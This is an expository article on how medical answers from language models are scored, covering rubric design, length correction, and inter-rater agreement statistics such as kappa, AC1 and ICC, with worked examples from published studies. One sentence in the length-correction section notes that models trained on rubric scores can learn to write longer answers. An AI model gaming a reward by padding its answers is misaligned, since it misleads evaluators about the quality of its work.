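Maurya and colleagues publish a harm rate next to each score, which is the share of answers that contain an unsafe recommendation or an unsafe omission. This makes up for much of the weakness in their formula. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal scores, 67.1% and 66.8%, but their harm rates were 27.0% and 47.5%. This comparison may be biased, because the main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the lowest harm rate, 12.8%.

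The task can also limit what a rubric rewards. The benchmark's instructions told models not to ask clarifying questions, which are part of what makes answer B good.

In *BANTMEDQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) cap the scores of answers that contain certain serious errors. They collected 1,804 medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted in Facebook groups, and had doctors write a reference answer to each. Two physicians then scored models' answers to a sample of the questions against the reference answers, using a five-point scale: 0 for completely incorrect, 0.25 for mostly incorrect, 0.5 for partially correct, 0.75 for mostly correct and 1 for completely correct. If an answer contained harmful advice about medication, missed a warning sign that called for urgent referral, or invented clinical information, the physicians had to put it in the lowest tiers, however fluent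 or complete the rest was. Answer A would presumably get 0 or 0.25. The instruction doesn't define the lowest tiers exactly, so two careful raters could still apply it differently. The physicians gave the same score to 62.5% of the answers and scores no more than one step apart to 93.8%.

A cap also has to be in the instructions given to every grader. Ahmed and colleagues had a model grader score answers on the same five points, but the prompt they print for it doesn't include the cap. On questions in standard Bangla, the grader gave all eight models higher scores than the physicians did. GPT-5-Mini, for example, got 80% from the grader and 58% from the physicians. The paper attributes this to a known tendency of model graders to favour fluent, confident text. That may well be right, but the missing cap could also explain part of the gap. Only a rerun with the full instructions would show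 how much.

### Thresholds and conditions

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) worried about a different weakness of averages, that an answer can earn credit for scattered details while missing the point. Each of their 2,500 Chinese cases has 30 equally weighted yes/no criteria. An answer that meets fewer than 10 scores zero, and each criterion met from the tenth on adds 1/21 of the full score. The eleven models tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule.

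An answer can pass the threshold by meeting any ten criteria, so it could pass and still recommend the wrong drug. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't capture how severe an error is. Although the formula is meant to expose inadequate answers, it can also give a higher score to a model that produces more of them. For example, if one model meets 15 of the 30 criteria on every case and another alternates between 5 and 25, both average 15. The first scores 6/21, or 28.6%, on every case. The second scores zero on half its cases and 16/21 on the rest, for an average of 38.1%.

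Dhole and colleagues object more generally to adding up criteria as if they were independent. In medicine, one fact can change how the rest of an answer should be scored. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a caveat should lose points that it might have earned for another patient. They instead translate rubrics into short computer programs, which can contain conditions and overrides as well as sums.

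So far this has helped little with medical answers. In a test on HealthBench questions, where guessing would score 50%, the best program picked a physician's answer over one written for a mismatched rubric in 53% of pairs. A language model that judged the criteria one at a time managed 52%, and GPT-5.5 without any rubric 64%. The poor result may be due mainly to the criteria, which were general ones for the whole benchmark rather than HealthBench's own items for each conversation. The physicians' answers, which the test counts as the right choice, may also not always have been better.

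### Correcting for length

Rubrics that list desirable content tend to reward long answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their own answers to 285 of the ClinConsensus cases. Other physicians scored these answers, which met only 34% of the criteria. Each of the eleven models averaged more, but the comparison is loose, since a model graded the models' answers, which covered the full, larger set of cases. The physicians' low score doesn't necessarily mean they gave worse advice, because busy doctors leave out what seems unnecessary and lose points if the checklist includes it. In WHBench, the clinicians' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500.

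HealthBench Professional corrects each score for length:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2000)

Here s is the rubric score on a scale where 1 is full marks, length is the number of characters in the answer, and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 4,400 characters is 2,400 characters above 2,000, so the correction is 0.0000294 × 2,400 = 0.071, and the answer loses about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points. If answer B is 400 characters long, it gains about 5 points, so the length correction alone would put it almost 12 points ahead of the 4,400-character answer.

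The correction mostly affects padding. A sentence of 100 characters lowers the score by about 0.3 points. In the warfarin rubric above, the question about bleeding is worth 5 of 25 points, or 20 on a 100-point scale, so adding it would raise the score. Even a criterion worth 1 of the 25 points would offset the deduction for about 1,360 characters. But a useful warning that isn't in the rubric only lowers the score.

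The size of c is also a choice. For HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations from the original benchmark, OpenAI uses 0.0000784, at which the 4,400-character answer would lose about 19 points instead of 7. A correction that large can change which of two models ranks higher, so researchers should publish scores with and without it. The adjusted scores are especially important because models trained to raise rubric scores can learn to write longer answers.

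### Yes/no items against graded scales

*A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters do better with many narrow yes/no items or a few graded scales. Experts, non-experts and model graders scored answers about metabolic health, which covers diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The answers drew on information about the individual person. Raters scored them with Likert scales, which offer ordered points such as "poor" to "excellent", and with precise yes/no questions, limited to those relevant to the case to keep the list manageable.

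Raters agreed more closely when they answered yes/no questions than when they used Likert scales, and scoring took about half as long. The time saved considerably lowers the cost of a study that pays clinicians by the hour.

The cause of the higher agreement is less clear. The yes/no questions had fewer response options, but they were also narrower and fitted to the case, and either difference could have made them easier to agree on. A graded scale with equally specific anchors might produce nearly as much agreement. Higher agreement makes the ratings more reliable, but not necessarily more valid.

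Medical schools met this problem decades earlier in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where students move between stations and deal with actors who play patients. Examiners can tick off actions on a checklist ("asks about allergies") or give a *global rating* of how well the student did overall. Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) compared the two in *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*. They found that global ratings by expert examiners were more consistent from station to station and distinguished better between levels of training, even though checklists look more objective. Giving the examiners a checklist as well didn't improve their global ratings.

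*OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 practising family physicians, who each interviewed two actors for 15 minutes. The experienced physicians did best on global ratings but significantly worse than the students and residents on checklists. A likely reason is that experienced doctors use the first few replies to rule things out and then skip the questions they no longer need, while beginners work through the whole list. Language models resemble the beginners in that they can easily produce a thorough list. The physicians who met 34% of the ClinConsensus criteria may have lost points for the same reason as the experienced physicians in the 1999 study.

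The OSCE findings don't directly contradict Mallinar and colleagues. The OSCE examiners were experts who watched a whole encounter, and the studies mainly tested whether scores reflected skill, not whether two raters agreed. Together, the evidence favours using yes/no items for actions whose presence or absence settles the matter, such as a warning against ibuprofen, and an expert's overall rating for whether the answer dealt sensibly with the patient's problem. An overall rating can also pick up a danger that the checklist doesn't cover.

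### Ceilings, vague anchors and halo

A scale can't separate good answers from better ones if nearly all of them get top marks. This is called a *ceiling effect*. In *Conversational Medical AI* (2024), patients rated their conversations with a medical assistant called Mo at 3.72 out of 4 for empathy, and a control group rated theirs at 3.70. For trust, the averages were 3.63 and 3.65. The two services may have been equally good, but even a perfect service could have beaten the control group's empathy score by only 0.3.

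Yes/no rubrics can also fail to distinguish between models. InclusionMed ran eight models on eight shortlisted medical benchmarks. It dropped three because scores were too close to the maximum, and a fourth, HealthBench, because it separated the models too little.

Harder cases keep scores away from the top of the scale, but the scores then depend on how the cases were chosen. Zheng and colleagues removed every case on which the three models they used for screening scored above 50%, so the low scores in ClinConsensus partly reflect that selection and don't show how well a model would answer an ordinary patient. Failure rates can also distinguish models whose average scores are near the maximum. Two models may both average close to +2 for harmlessness even though one gives dangerous advice in 1 answer out of 100 and the other in 1 out of 1,000, a difference that matters a great deal if millions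 of people use them.

Vague anchors make scores ambiguous at any level of quality. On MOOVE, a score of −1 can mean that an answer might mislead or that it leaves out an important constraint, and 0 can mean that it is half right or that it would be fine in another hospital. Dhole and colleagues cite older research on school assessment, which found that vague criteria lead raters to interpret a rubric differently or fall back on their overall impression. Agreement between two model graders in WHBench fits this finding, with a kappa of 0.50 for completeness, where the criteria name particular content, but only 0.29 for communication quality and 0.19 for handling uncertainty. Clinicians might show a different pattern.

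Gumus found that scoring an empty answer is an easy way to catch badly worded criteria, because an empty answer should meet none of them. In the first trial, however, the model grader marked the criterion for refusing to answer as met in 14 of 30 cases, because it counted a blank answer as a refusal. Gumus changed the wording to require an explicit refusal, and all 745 criteria then passed the test. The same test would work with clinicians as graders, and a study could add a long, polite but irrelevant answer to see whether it earns points for anything other than style.

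Even with clear anchors, a rater's overall impression of an answer can affect their score for every criterion. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this the *halo* effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly for physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence, leadership and character. A clinician who admires answer A's tone may score its accuracy too generously. Another, who sees it recommend ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, may mark down its empathy too.

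Scores on MOOVE's criteria rise and fall together. When an answer failed on accuracy or harmlessness, Elhassan and colleagues found lower scores on all the other criteria, including clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. They conclude that unsafe answers tend to be poor on every criterion. A halo effect, where a rater's impression of one criterion affects their scores on others, would produce the same pattern, and the study's analysis doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by inserting one dangerous sentence into an otherwise unchanged answer and checking whether its clarity score falls, or by having different clinicians score different criteria.

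If the halo effect is strong, five criteria provide much less evidence than five independent scores would, and elaborate weights add little. The effect can also let a dangerous answer get past a failure rule. Answer A, for example, would pass if its pleasant manner raised its accuracy score from −1 to 0 and its harmlessness score from −2 to 0.

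## How is agreement between raters measured?

A second clinician who was less impressed by answer A's manner might still have failed it. Researchers compare raters' scores to find out how much a result depends on who did the rating. Several statistics measure agreement, and they can give very different values for the same ratings. The choice depends mainly on the number of raters and the kind of rating.

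| Statistic | Raters | Kind of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | two, or every pair in a larger group | categories, such as safe or unsafe |
| Cohen's kappa | the same two throughout | unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | the same two throughout | ordered scales |
| Fleiss' kappa | a fixed number per answer, usually three or more | unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more, with gaps allowed | categories, ordered scales or numbers |
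| Gwet's AC1 | two or more | unordered categories, especially when one is rare |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | two or more | numerical scores |

The same statistics can compare a model grader with physicians.

### Agreement and chance

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers that two raters put in the same category. It is easy to understand, but raters can often agree by chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, has an example in which two observers agree on 68% of cases, exactly the rate expected by chance, given how often each observer uses each category.

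Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. To find chance agreement, an analyst multiplies the rates at which the two raters use each category and adds up the products.

Suppose that two physicians judge whether each of 100 answers is safe (the numbers are invented).

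| | Physician 2: safe | Physician 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician 1: safe** | 90 | 4 |
| **Physician 1: unsafe** | 4 | 2 |

In a simple example, two raters label 100 answers as safe or unsafe and agree on 92. Each calls 94% of the answers safe and 6% unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If they had instead agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe answers, and each had called 4 of the other 8 safe, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

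### Why rare harm lowers kappa

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) shows that kappa depends strongly on how common a category is. Suppose two physicians each correctly classify 95% of safe answers and 95% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of answers no matter how many are unsafe. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 if half the answers are unsafe, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are.

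Gwet thinks the usual correction for chance is too large in such cases, because raters guess only when they are unsure. His alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. The estimate is based on the assumption that raters guess more when their answers are split more evenly between the categories. With two categories, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of answers that the raters put in one of them. For the two physicians, p is 0.06 and chance agreement is 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

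That high value comes almost entirely from the 90 answers that both physicians called safe. In one of Gwet's own examples, two raters classify 125 cases as positive or negative. They agree that 118 are positive and disagree on the other seven. Agreement is 94%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet regards this as a paradox because the raters seem to agree well, and AC1 is 0.94. But in a safety study where "negative" meant "unsafe", AC1 would be this high even though none of the seven answers flagged as unsafe was flagged by both raters.

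Kappa's low value also reflects a real problem with the labels. If 10 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, a physician who is right 95% of the time will flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 safe ones. Most of the flags will be false alarms, so a kappa of 0.14 is a good reason not to trust a single "unsafe" label. However, kappa doesn't show which category's labels are unreliable.

A safety study therefore needs the *specific agreement* on "unsafe":

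specific agreement = 2 × both unsafe / (2 × both unsafe + split)

The two physicians' specific agreement on "unsafe" is 4 / (4 + 8), or 0.33, so when one calls an answer unsafe, the other has a one-in-three chance of doing the same. Their specific agreement on "safe" is 0.96. Cicchetti and Feinstein, whom Gwet cites for describing the paradox in 1990, recommended reporting agreement separately for each category.

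Studies should report the number of flagged answers next to this figure. Only ten answers in the example got an "unsafe" rating from either physician, so the data are compatible with a specific agreement from about 0.05 to 0.71. It is better still to print the whole two-by-two table, because readers can then calculate every coefficient above and see whether one physician flags more answers than the other. Such a difference can raise kappa. If physician 1 alone had flagged all eight disputed answers, kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.31.

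### Ordered scales and larger groups

On a five-point scale, scores of +1 and +2 are closer to agreement than scores of −2 and +2, but ordinary kappa counts both pairs as disagreements. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit for scores that are close. Analysts often use quadratic weights, which square the distance between scores to set the penalty, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

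The weights can change the result a lot. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reprints the diagnoses of two neurologists who classified 149 patients in Winnipeg as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for only 64 patients (43%), for an unweighted kappa of 0.21. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.52, largely because 38 of the 85 disagreements were between the adjacent categories "certain" and "probable".

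Weighted kappa also gives the same credit for every one-point gap. On the MOOVE scale, a disagreement between 0 and −1 counts the same as one between +1 and +2, even though only the first is about whether the answer fails. A study that reports failure rates should therefore also convert the scores to pass or fail and calculate specific agreement on the failures.

For three or more raters, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of rater pairs who agree on each answer. If two of three physicians call an answer safe and the third calls it unsafe, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that answer is one-third. The analyst averages these shares over all answers and corrects for chance using the group's overall rate for each category. Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa can be low when one category is rare.

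Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, so alpha can handle categories, ordered scales and numbers. It also allows missing ratings, which makes it useful when each clinician rates only some of the answers.

### The intraclass correlation

The ICC is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. It comes in several forms, and only some of them count a difference in raters' strictness as error. If one clinician gives three answers 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, the second clinician scores every answer one point lower. The ICC for *consistency* ignores that difference and is 1, while the ICC for *absolute agreement* counts it as error and is 0.67.

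Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, describe six forms of the intraclass correlation. The forms differ in whether the same raters score every answer, whether differences in raters' strictness count as disagreement, and whether the result applies to one rater or to the average of several. In their example, four judges rate six things, and the forms give values from 0.17 to 0.91. Shrout and Fleiss complain that researchers often don't report which form they used.

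If the same clinicians score every model and the study only ranks the models, consistency is usually enough, because a strict clinician lowers all the models' scores. A study that reports a failure rate needs absolute agreement, because a stricter clinician will score more answers below the failure threshold.

The ICC for an average is higher than the ICC for a single rater because individual errors partly cancel out. The *Spearman–Brown formula*, or step-up formula, gives the increase:

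ICC for the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the single-rater ICC. It was 0.269 for the three psychiatrists studied by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. For their average, the formula gives 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525. It can also be solved for the number of raters needed to reach a target R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

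For a target of 0.80, the calculation gives 10.9, so a study would need 11 raters. Shrout and Fleiss recommend planning with the lower end of the confidence interval for r. Using that value, 0.245 here, raises the number to 13. The calculation assumes that the additional raters would resemble the first three.

The higher reliability of an average rating applies only to the average, not to individual raters. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which the average rating of 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90, but a single observer's rating had a reliability below 0.30. The investigator reported only the first figure and drew conclusions about single observers. Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting both figures in such cases.

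*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports both single-rater and averaged ICCs. Its 15 experts rated counselling conversations between AI systems. On one criterion, the ICC was 0.20 for a single expert and 0.79 for an average of 15. On another, it was 0.03 and 0.30. Only 8 to 10 of the experts rated each conversation, so the 15-rater values overstate the reliability of the study's scores. With nine raters, a single-rater ICC of 0.20 corresponds to an averaged ICC of 0.69. The single-rater value is the relevant one for a study with one rating per answer, such as the first Med-PaLM study.

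### When the answers are all similar

The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose clinicians' scores typically miss an answer's true quality by half a point, which is an error variance of 0.25. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of one point, its variance is 1 and the single-rater ICC is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a point, the ICC is 0.0625 / 0.3125, or 0.20, even though the clinicians are just as accurate. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*.

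Krippendorff's alpha can be negative even when raters mostly agree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), four trained psychology students rated how far 15 models recognised that a simulated user was developing psychosis over 30 days. Alpha was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose replies changed during the conversation. It was negative for four models that never got past the lowest point on the scale, even though the students agreed most on these models. There was so little real variation in these models' ratings that a few stray ones were enough to push alpha below zero.

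Weighted kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread. In *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2026), two specialists scored 1,800 answers from one to five. They gave identical scores to 88.4% of answers for accuracy and 89.9% for overall quality, and never differed by more than one point. But weighted kappa was 0.780 for accuracy and 0.876 for quality. Much of the difference between the two kappas probably arises because the accuracy scores were bunched together: depending on the model, 73.5% to 88.0% of answers had a final score of 4. The published figures imply that chance would have produced an average squared difference between the specialists' scores of about 0.53 for accuracy and 0.81 for quality, so a similar number of disagreements lowered kappa more for accuracy.

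A low ICC can therefore mean careless raters or similar answers. Adding some deliberately terrible answers would raise the ICC even if the raters were no better. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026), three physicians scored the accuracy of 175 answers from seven models and reached a single-rater ICC of 0.852. The models' average scores ranged from 2.64 to 4.77 out of 5, and the same physicians might well get a lower ICC if all seven models were good. A study can help readers distinguish careless raters from similar answers by reporting the spread of the scores and the typical gap between raters in scale points.

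The percentage of answers that two raters score within one point of each other is a weak substitute for the typical gap between their scores. When most answers get a 4, a rater who gave every answer a 4 without reading it would almost always be within one point of a careful colleague.

### What published studies report

Blinded studies of medical answers often have two specialists score the answers and settle their disagreements, then report one coefficient as evidence of reliability. In a typical example, *ChatGPT-5 versus other mainstream large language models* (Cang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), two retinal specialists scored 150 answers about diabetic eye disease on five criteria. When their scores differed by two points or more, they discussed the answer and agreed on a score. The abstract reports an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.87, and the results section reports a range of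 0.839 to 0.877 across the criteria.

Those values are high, but the description doesn't make clear whether the ICC applies to one specialist or to the average of two. If it applies to the average, reversing the step-up formula gives about 0.77 for one specialist. The ICC also doesn't show how often the specialists disagreed about whether an answer was dangerous.

Xie and colleagues report exact agreement and weighted kappa for each criterion, based on the scores two specialists gave before a third settled their disagreements. The main analysis used the single final score. The agreement figures imply that the first two specialists disagreed on the accuracy of about 209 of the 1,800 answers.

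Reporting agreement separately for each criterion is important because a single overall coefficient can hide wide differences. In *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes* (Salmi, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), a neuro-oncologist and a patient scored answers to questions about a clinical note. Their agreement (AC1) was 0.53 for relevance but −0.23 for the use of evidence.

Studies lose the most information when raters confer before anyone records a score. *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recruited 16 physicians in two panels of eight. Each panel discussed an answer and gave it one score per criterion, so the study could measure agreement only between the panels. A panel's score of 5 out of 10 might mean that all eight members thought the answer mediocre, or that half thought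 it good and half thought it dangerous. It might also reflect the opinion of the most senior or most talkative member.

Discussion can improve a rating, for example when one physician points out a drug interaction that the other missed. But a consensus score alone doesn't show how much the discussion affected the result. In the invented example, the two physicians disagreed on eight answers. The failure rate would be 2% if they then agreed that all eight were safe, and 10% if they agreed that all eight were unsafe. If a study published only the final ratings, readers would see one of these figures and not know that the other had been possible. Researchers can avoid this by having everyone rate independently first and publishing those ratings along with the consensus.

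Many papers also describe their coefficient with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from Landis and Koch, who called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They introduced the divisions to discuss the multiple sclerosis data and called them "clearly arbitrary". The Winnipeg neurologists' agreement is fair on this scale without weights and moderate with them. The two physicians' agreement on the same 100 answers is fair by kappa, but almost perfect if the labels are also applied to AC1.

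Other conventions have different cut-offs. In the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues use, an ICC of 0.65 is "good", but an alpha of 0.65 is too low to support conclusions. No cut-off suits every purpose, because the agreement a study needs depends on how it will use the ratings. If clinicians often disagree about single answers, their ratings may still be useful for comparing two models' averages over 1,000 answers, but their agreement could be far too low for deciding whether one answer is safe to show a patient.

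## Why do qualified experts disagree about the same answer?

A low kappa or ICC shows that clinicians' ratings differ, but not why. One clinician may be stricter than the others, which an analyst can correct for. Or clinicians may have different ideas of a good answer, in which case somebody has to decide whose idea counts. In two 2026 studies that seem to contradict each other, who did the rating hardly mattered among 186 physicians but mattered a great deal among three psychiatrists.

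### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. In Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book, two judges sentence the same ten offenders. One judge may give longer sentences on average (*level noise*). The judges may also rank the offenders differently, because one is harder on repeat offenders and the other on those who hurt vulnerable victims (*pattern noise*). A judge who is tired or in a hurry may give a different sentence than on another day (*occasion noise*).

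Clinicians' ratings can vary in the same ways:

rating = quality of the answer + rater's general leniency + rater's reaction to this particular answer + effects of the occasion

A clinician who marks every answer a point lower than colleagues do adds level noise. If one clinician always marks down a cold tone and another always marks down a missing emergency number, they will rank the answers differently, which adds pattern noise. A clinician who reads the warfarin answers at the end of a long shift may also miss the word "ibuprofen".

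An analyst can remove level noise by subtracting each clinician's average score from their ratings, provided that the clinicians rated comparable answers. Adding clinicians reduces the effect of pattern noise on the average score. To measure occasion noise, researchers have to ask the same clinician to rate the same answer again, after enough time to forget it.

Doctors fairly often change their opinion of the same case. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of medical decisions. In one of them, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases at different times, and for 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the responses changed.

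### The HealthBench physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in these yes/no labels, the criterion for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. Seven physicians were outliers, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion affected how often answers passed, but explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The wording of the criteria and the length of the answers were also poor predictors of disagreement.

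Borgohain and Mariathas connect this result with *case specificity*, a finding from medical education research. In 1978, Elstein and colleagues reported that a doctor's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. Norman and colleagues later found, with 6,342 medical students, that about 80% of the error variance came from individual test items. Borgohain and Mariathas call their own figure of 81.8% strikingly consistent with that finding.

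The match is less impressive than it looks, because the 81.8% includes differences between the answers as well as disagreement between physicians. The statistical model has no term for the answer itself, so even if every physician agrees that one answer asks about bleeding and another does not, that difference becomes part of the 81.8%.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 62% of the variation in the labels is disagreement about the same case, and about 38% reflects differences between cases that the physicians agreed on. With yes/no labels, the variance between two raters of the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.113 here, and the total variance is 0.181. The split corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37.

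That kappa is also the right figure to compare with other studies. Borgohain and Mariathas instead compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 from clinicians who used Likert scales. But the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in leniency, so unlike an ICC, it is better when low.

Exactly two raters judged 94.1% of the cases, so when they split, it is hard to know why they disagreed. If physicians in general would divide 87% to 13% on every case, two chosen at random would disagree about 22.5% of the time. The rate would be the same if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. A typical split could reflect a real controversy or one rater holding a view that few physicians share.

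Nobody rated a case twice, either, so the data can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the 81.8%. They base this on *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), in which pathologists read the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, only 53% of the time. Looking for abnormal cells on a slide is very different from checking a written answer, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

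Borgohain and Mariathas also conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree about borderline ones. Their figures support this better for good answers than for bad ones. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases in the group with pass rates above 94%, but on 38.5% in the lowest group, which covers all pass rates below 50%. That group mixes borderline answers with clearly bad ones, so its disagreement rate doesn't show how well physicians agree on the clearly bad ones, which matter most for safety.

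### Missing information

The most useful result concerns the kind of uncertainty in each question, which physicians had separately labelled for part of the dataset.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Suppose the patient with the swollen knee had not mentioned warfarin. One physician might assume a healthy runner and pass an answer that suggests ibuprofen, while another might assume an elderly patient on several drugs and fail it. But when the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, physicians who know this can still agree on whether an answer includes that caveat.

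The effect is large for the questions concerned but explains only 3.4% of the overall variation in disagreement. The three groups also contain different questions, which may have differed in other ways. Still, the problem is easy to fix, because whoever writes the test questions can add the patient's age, medicines and history. Doing so makes the questions less realistic, since real patients leave these details out, and a good response to an incomplete question is to ask for them.

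How much disagreement a study finds can depend heavily on which two people it compares. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged 50 answers to cases with missing information and reached a kappa of only 0.47. But one of them agreed with the study's author on 47 of the 50 answers, for a kappa of 0.88, so missing information doesn't always lead clinicians to disagree.

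### The three psychiatrists

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and collected 360 answers from four models. Three certified psychiatrists discussed the anchors and compared practice ratings in a 90-minute calibration session. Each then rated all 360 answers alone on eight criteria, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

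| Criterion | ICC, single rater | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
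| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and found three different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked about each answer, "could this hurt someone?" Answers that avoided direct harm generally passed, even if they had limited therapeutic use, which helps explain A's high marks. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. B considered a safe but cold answer a failure because the user might close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context, on the grounds that an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another and that a chatbot lacks information about how isolated its user is or whom the user can turn to.

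The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of a chatbot's role. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a score of 2. In the interview, C said that only answers reminding the user that they came from an AI, not a professional, earned a high mark. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

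Jafari and colleagues regard both positions as clinically defensible and conclude that better measurement can't resolve the disagreement. A simpler explanation for part of it is the rubric's wording. The anchor for 2 begins "No disclaimer", and the anchor for 4 requires both a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when needed. C applied the requirement for a statement strictly, while A gave more weight to the recommendation. If the rubric had asked a separate yes/no question about each part, A and C would probably have given the same answers. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the researchers could have addressed that openly when setting the weights.

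The paper also misreads C's scores for harm. In the printed rubric, a 5 on the two harm criteria means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C saw the least harm of any rater. The paper takes higher scores to mean more harm and describes C as the rater who saw the most. C was strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm, which doesn't fit the paper's description of a rater who found the answers worse in every way.

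The interviews are valuable because researchers who run rating studies rarely ask raters for their reasons. But the psychiatrists explained their ratings after the fact. Each outlook also had only one representative, so the study can't show whether other psychiatrists who put safety first would score like A.

### How far the studies conflict

The HealthBench physicians agreed with one another only moderately more than the psychiatrists did, with a kappa of about 0.37 compared with a pooled ICC of 0.269. The two statistics are nearly equivalent for yes/no labels. The studies differ mainly in how much of the disagreement they attribute to individual raters.

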